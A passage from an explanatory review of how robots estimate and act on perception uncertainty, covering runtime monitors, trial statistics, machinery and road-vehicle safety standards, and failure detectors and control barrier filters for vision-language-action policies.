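| Aircraft position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Basic image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of all the images. Rejecting that many at random would catch 40.8% of the errors. Only the monitor that checks values inside the network did much better than chance. The image-property monitor was more useful on damaged images, but it sometimes rejected nearly all of them. With the mildest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the detector was still right on 68%. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They tested the monitors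 on single images rather than whole landings, so the effect on accidents is unknown.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, states that a good evaluation should show that a monitor keeps availability high, runs fast enough on the system's hardware, and guarantees that the system never reaches a safety-critical state. Trials alone can't establish that guarantee, because they can only provide an upper estimate of how often failures happen.

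### How many trials are enough?

If a robot fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e* to the power of −*np*, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, so

upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

The drone in the SafeLand study missed nobody in its landing zone in 60 flights, but that is compatible with a miss rate as high as one flight in 20 (3/60). The simulated aircraft never left its permitted area in 900 runs, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at one run in 300 (3/900), but only for the conditions in that simulator.

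When there are some failures, the calculation gives a range. CoSMO's real robot entered a safety zone in five of 30 trials, or 16.7%. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors:

|5/30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30)

The robot entered a safety zone in five of 30 trials, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. Even if a comparison robot had entered one in ten of 30 trials, the difference could easily have been luck.

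Comparing two robots takes many more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly this many trials of each robot:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rate without the signal | Rate with the signal | Trials of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
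| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 |

A few hundred trials can show that a signal halves the rate of a common failure. Serious injuries should be far rarer, and detecting even a halving in the rate of rare failures takes hundreds of thousands of trials.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Suppose a team runs 20 trials in each of five buildings, and results within a building have a correlation of 0.2. The 100 trials then contain about as much information as 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 21, independent ones. If none of the 100 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% instead of 3%. Testing in more buildings would help more than repeating trials in the same corridors.

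### What simulation adds and leaves out

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight and replay the same scenario with and without the signal. Suppose a robot crashes in 13 of 100 scenarios without the signal and in six of 100 with it. If these were two separate sets of scenarios, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. Suppose instead that they were the same 100 scenarios, and the robot crashed in five either way, in eight only without the signal, and in one only with it. Chance would then produce a result at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time.

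But the arithmetic applies only to situations that the engineers programmed into the simulator. Suppose that a simulator reproduces 99% of what a robot will meet, and that the robot fails half the time in the missing 1%. Its true failure rate is at least 0.5%, yet a million simulated runs without a failure would seem to put it below 0.0003%. More failure-free runs would lower that estimate without changing the true rate.

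The runway study is an example of this limit. Its dataset also contains real footage, but Dario and colleagues left that out because their detector was trained only on computer-generated images. They simulated bad conditions by artificially degrading the images in five ways, including adding fog and blur. The results are much less informative about other conditions, such as a wet runway at sunset.

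Simulations can miss dangers they weren't designed to count. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident in which a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. A simulation that counted only collisions with people would have recorded no accident. The article recommends assessing the risks at each site before the robot arrives, which a US standard for mobile robots now requires.

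### Should a learned estimate count as a safety function?

A safety function is a part of a machine's control system that protects people, such as one that stops a robot when someone steps into its path. Under the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, engineers give it a performance level (PL) from a, the lowest, to e. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists what goes into the rating: the amount of redundancy, the average time before a channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, and the system's resistance to a single cause disabling several channels at once. The rating also includes the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in a million for PL d.

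Engineers calculate a robot's failure rate from the known failure rates of parts such as sensors and relays, because testing one robot for 3 million hours would take 340 years. The calculation doesn't work when a network labels a person "road", because no part has failed.

EHS Today makes the main technical argument for keeping learned models out of safety functions, which is that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. It argues that the part that stops a 3,000-pound vehicle should follow "defined, verifiable logic" and work even when the navigation software misreads the scene.

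Such logic can be very simple. A certified sensor measures the distance to the nearest object, and the robot stops if that is less than

person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. The separation limit is then about 3 metres. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres a second, the limit falls to about 1 metre. The calculation doesn't use the network's labels, so an overconfident network can't make it wrong.

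The main weakness of a laser scanner that measures only distance is also its lack of labels. It can't tell a person from a plastic curtain, so in a busy warehouse a 3-metre limit would make the robot stop constantly. A scanner that measures at ankle height may also miss a load that sticks out higher up. The approach works even less well at road speeds. At 20 metres a second, a car would hardly move in traffic if it stopped for every object within its 29-metre stopping distance, and a short-range scanner would react too late. Guerin and colleagues write that pedestrian detection currently has no valid alternative to complex machine learning.

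Two trade articles in Supply & Demand Chain Executive make the practical case for smarter perception. *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction* predicts that human-detection models will drive the next generation of warehouse safety and argues that safety should not detract from performance. *Warehouse Safety* points out that forklift drivers stop reacting urgently to warnings that constantly sound when there is no real danger. Both problems are real, but neither shows that a learned model is reliable enough to replace a certified stop.

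Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, try to bring AI perception inside the safety system. They use a language model to translate written safety rules into conditions a computer can check, then run perception, computing and control in two parallel channels. They describe their prototype as a path towards PL d, not as a certified product. Two channels are a good defence against a broken circuit board, but both may miss the same person if they rely on networks with the same blind spot.

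Critics of learned safety functions have the better argument where a simple stop is practical, as it often is for slow robots. But a performance level measures how reliably a device performs its specified function, not whether that function covers every danger. For example, a scanner aimed too low can work perfectly and still miss an obstacle above its beam.

### What the standards require

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, leaves the choice of technology largely to the designer but specifies how reliable each safety function must be. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives the default levels in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A protective stop, which safety devices trigger, needs performance level (PL) d, while an emergency stop needs only PL c. Umbreit calls the annex with these levels informative, but the contents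 list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) marks it as normative, meaning mandatory. A designer can depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment, but an uncertainty estimate that triggered the protective stop would normally have to be part of a system that reaches PL d.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) limits the series to workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robots are working adults. Part 2 also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. Delivery robots on pavements and helper robots in homes therefore need other standards.

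For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers perception that works as built but isn't good enough. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings, including those of complex sensors and algorithms. It applies when a working network labels a pedestrian "road", whereas ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken camera cable. ISO's contents list for the standard includes an evaluation of the remaining risk, a recommendation on whether to release the system, and observation after release, which can reveal conditions that the tests left out.

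ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for the AI parts of a vehicle. It describes properties that a developer can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim". The draft's table of contents includes metrics, threshold design, and data, all relevant to an uncertainty signal. But the specification doesn't give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO lists both road-vehicle documents as due for revision.

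Standards bodies have not ruled out learned safety functions. ISO (2021) left AI-based safety sensors out of its report on machine learning in machinery, but ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes a planned specification with requirements for both.

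A slow robot with a non-AI safety function can use an uncertainty signal without relying on it to protect people. The signal may slow the robot or widen its margins, but it must not shrink the scanner's stopping zone or delay the stop. The scanner can then still stop the robot if the network gives a wrong output with high confidence, while needlessly high uncertainty mostly causes delays. The two layers must also be able to run at the same time, which Uber's system and Volvo's emergency braking could not do in Tempe.

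A fast car has no simple backup that covers its whole stopping distance, so its developer has to make a safety case for the learned perception itself. That requires evidence from a very large number of varied encounters with people, including real-world ones. A software update can change which people the network misses, so results from the old version count towards the new one only if the developer can show that they still apply.

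## What changes when a robot has no separate segmentation step?

Engineers can check a robot's perception most easily when it produces output they can inspect, such as a label for every pixel. Two newer designs make checking harder. A vision-language model can describe objects in free-form text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" directly into movements, and may produce no labels at all.

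### Entropy without a fixed list

Entropy depends on the list of labels. Suppose a network splits all its probability for a pixel equally among "sofa", "couch" and "settee". The entropy is 1.58 bits, the same as for a pixel that could equally be road, person or pavement, even though the three labels mean the same thing. A model that writes free text can describe the same object in a vast number of ways. It gives each word a probability as it writes, but a low probability may only mean that another word would have worked as well.

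One solution is to compare places instead of labels. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Uncertainty Alignment for Robotic Scene Understanding* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) does this for robots such as smart wheelchairs, whose users might say "I'm feeling hungry" instead of naming a room. The system labels rooms rather than pixels, despite the paper's title. It divides a scanned floor into rooms, takes pictures of each one, and uses a vision-language model to score how well the pictures match the request. Softmax then turns the scores into shares across all the rooms.

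These shares shrink as the number of suitable rooms grows. In a small home, two suitable rooms might get 0.4 each, while in a large building ten might get 0.095 each. A conformal cut-off of 0.2 would select both rooms in the home and none in the building. Xu and colleagues therefore add rooms, best match first, until their combined share passes a calibrated total. If that total is 0.75, they select both rooms in the home and eight of the ten in the building.

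The tests covered 14 floors with 400 rooms. The overlap between the selected and correct rooms, calculated like IoU, averaged 28.9% for the new method, 19.3% for a fixed conformal cut-off and 9.0% for a model's own list of suitable rooms. Even the best figure is low, since a set of three rooms that includes the only correct one would score 33%. For "I'm feeling hungry", the new method scored 16.9% and the fixed cut-off 16.7%.

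The statistical guarantee is also weak. Xu and colleagues set the error rate at 30% because that gave the best overlap on validation data, not because of how much error a user could tolerate. They argue that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution because the same model scored both, but the buildings themselves can still differ. All the tests used scans of buildings, with no robot.

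### Comparing descriptions from several views

A robot can also describe the same object several times and check whether the descriptions agree. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) adds this check to DAAAM, a system that stores descriptions of objects in a robot's memory. *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory* (Zewe, 2026) gives an example in which the new system, UQ-DAAAM, first described a chimney as a squirrel and corrected the description after using another view. If a robot makes this kind of mistake and stores a defibrillator as a fire extinguisher, it may be unable to find the defibrillator in an emergency.

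UQ-DAAAM works as follows:

- A segmentation model outlines objects without naming them, and a tracker follows each one from frame to frame.
- The system picks three views in which the object is large and central, and a captioning model describes each.
- A text encoder turns each description into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar any two descriptions are.
- If the descriptions disagree too much, the system adds up to two more views.
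- A language model merges the descriptions, preferring the later ones where they conflict.

Leaving out a tiny constant, the uncertainty score is

u = log(det G) + 2 × (sum of 1 − p over the descriptions)

Here G is the table of similarities between descriptions, det G is its determinant, and p is the average probability the captioning model gave to the words of a description. If there are three descriptions and each pair has a similarity of 0.9, the determinant is 0.028 and its logarithm is −3.6. At a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.7, so the score is higher. The second term raises the score when the captioning model gave low probabilities to its words.

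Zhang and colleagues tested the memory by asking questions about recordings from a university campus. Accuracy on descriptive questions rose from 71.1% with the original DAAAM to 76.1%. It reached 73.8% when the extra views went to objects with poor views, without measuring uncertainty, so a little over half of the gain came without the uncertainty score. The average error in locating things fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, but on the longest recordings it rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres.

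### Agreement is not correctness

In the paper, 92.3% of the doubtful objects fell below the uncertainty threshold after the extra views, compared with 5.6% when the system assigned extra views at random. But the random method spread its views over all objects, so many of the doubtful ones probably got none.

The score also tends to fall as descriptions are added, even if they agree no better than before. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, going from three descriptions to five lowers the determinant from 0.50 to 0.19 and its logarithm by 0.98. If p is 0.9 for both new descriptions, the second term adds back only 0.4. The paper normalises its scores but doesn't mention a correction for the number of descriptions.

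The "probabilistic guarantees" in the paper's subtitle also concern this score. Zhang and colleagues assume that better views tend to add less new disagreement, and prove that a better view is then at least as likely as a worse one to lower the score. The proof doesn't show that the description is right, because several views can agree on the same mistake.

Merging can hide disagreement between views. In one of their examples, the first view of an object on the ground produced the description "manhole cover", and an extra view produced "pothole". The merged description mentions only the pothole, because the language model gives priority to later views. A wheeled robot can usually drive over a manhole cover but may get stuck in a pothole, so a planner would need both descriptions.

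UQ-DAAAM is also too slow to prevent collisions. It requests descriptions every 120 frames, which is every 12 seconds at the camera's ten frames a second. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 18 metres in that time. In the tests, the system processed the extra views while the program was shutting down and took them from images it had already recorded, so the robot never moved to get a better look. The system also ignores any outline that covers fewer than 400 pixels. A distant person 10 pixels wide and 25 high would get no description, and so no uncertainty score.

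### From images straight to movements

VLA policies remove more of the safeguard, because they may not produce labelled objects or map cells whose uncertainty can be measured. Some, such as OpenVLA, output movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs words, so engineers can still calculate the entropy of the predictions. But this measures uncertainty about which movement to make, not about what is in the scene. Entropy may be high when an arm could go around a cup equally well on either side, and very low when the arm is about to knock over a glass.

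In *SAFE* (unrelated to the road-anomaly study *SAFe*), Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) look for signs of failure inside the policy. They record the numbers in its final layer just before it produces a movement, and train a small network to turn them into a failure score. Training only requires people to mark whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong.

The table shows how well different signals separated failed from successful attempts in simulation, on tasks the detector was not trained on. Each figure is the percentage chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The first three columns use household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The last uses a different simulator, SimplerEnv, and another version of the π₀ policy.

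| Signal | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST | π₀ | π₀, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 50.0 | 58.6 | – | – |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
| Similarity to stored successes and failures | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| SAFE, simplest version | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 |

Token entropy was close to useless with OpenVLA. Disagreement between successive plans worked best with π₀-FAST but did slightly worse than guessing with π₀. SAFE was the most consistent, though not always the best. It adds less than a millisecond per step, while sampling ten movements instead of one made π₀ 1.5 times slower and π₀-FAST 2.2 times slower.

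Gu and colleagues also tested SAFE on a physical arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks. SAFE's simplest version was again the best at separating the successes from the failures. They scored the alarm on recorded attempts, so the results don't show what would happen if the arm stopped whenever the alarm sounded.

"Failure" here means an unfinished task. An arm that knocks over a glass but still puts the bowl on the plate counts as a success, while an arm that freezes harmlessly counts as a failure. A safety alarm would need training examples in which people had labeled the harm.

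### A guarantee about false alarms

SAFE uses conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that changes over the course of an attempt. It limits false alarms by calibrating the threshold on successful attempts. At a 10% setting, at most about 10% of new successful attempts should trigger an alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone instead calibrated their aircraft's alarm on failures, which limits missed failures and is more useful for safety.

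The paper adds that an alarm indicates failure "with nominal confidence 1−α", or 90% at this setting, but that doesn't follow. If five of 100 attempts fail and the alarm catches four of them, it also sounds in about 10% of the 95 successful attempts, so only four of roughly 13 or 14 alarms are correct.

The limit on false alarms also holds only if new attempts resemble the calibration attempts. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a SAFE-style detector on a physical arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and other changes. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over nine threshold settings.

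| Detector | F1 with π₀ | F1 with π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE-style | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With π₀, both detectors scored lower than an alarm that always sounds. A constant alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and the first row implies that about 58% of the π₀ attempts failed. A robot that always stopped would be useless, so the constant alarm isn't really better. But an F1 score of 0.41 is still poor, because random alarms would reach it by catching about a third of the failures.

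SAFECAST improves the detector by rerunning the policy with added distracting objects and reworded instructions, then using the new attempts for training and calibration. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes, and that the detector may still weaken under changes they didn't include. Their physical data are also limited, with only 31 successful attempts across the original training and calibration sets for π₀.

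### A labelled check around the policy

A failure score doesn't show where the danger is, so the robot can stop but doesn't know which way to move. A separate check could supply that information. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier systems that put such a check between a VLA policy and the motors, using a control barrier function. This is a rule that limits how fast a robot may approach the edge of an unsafe region. A simple version is

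maximum approach speed = k × (distance to the object − required clearance)

Suppose k is 1 per second, the required clearance from a glass is 10 centimetres, and the hand is 40 centimetres away. The approach speed limit is then 30 centimetres a second. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 50, the filter reduces it to 30 and leaves sideways movement unchanged, and the engineers don't have to retrain the policy.

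The filter can use segmentation labels to choose a clearance. Because the labels are explicit, engineers can see when a person is missing from the map and measure how often this happens. They can also apply the calibration and conformal methods that need labels, and change the clearance around people without changing how the arm picks up bowls. None of this is possible with a policy's internal numbers alone, which is the best argument for keeping a segmentation step even when the policy doesn't need one.

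But the filter depends on the segmentation network. It can't apply the right clearance to a person labelled as a post, and a false obstacle can stop the arm from finishing its task. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes rigid over-refusal as a weakness of control barrier functions. The filter also needs to know the task, because an arm told to pick up a knife has to touch it. Making an exception for the target works only if the system has identified the right object.

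A second network may also fail in the same conditions as the policy. Suppose the policy would hit something in 40 of 1,000 tasks, and the check misses 10% of obstacles. Four collisions remain if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, but 20 remain if dim light causes both and the check misses half of the obstacles in those cases. A depth sensor that limits the arm's movement without using labels would help with solid objects in the dark.

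Understanding the scene also takes time. The survey describes systems in which a vision-language model monitors the robot about once a second, while a geometric filter runs at the speed of the controller. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a model that takes 0.158 seconds on average to respond, while the controller sends a command every 0.0167 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels about 24 centimetres before the response arrives. The controller doesn't wait, so the collision check keeps running with the previous setting. With obstacles of the same shape and position, the system left 40.5 centimetres more room around a person than around a harmless object.

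The physical tests of SAFE and SAFECAST support the claim that a policy's internal state can help reveal a failing task, but they did not include a labelled filter. CoSMO used a labelled map in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, but not with a VLA policy. A fair test of a labelled filter on a physical arm would need an equally cautious control, such as keeping the same fixed distance from everything except the target.
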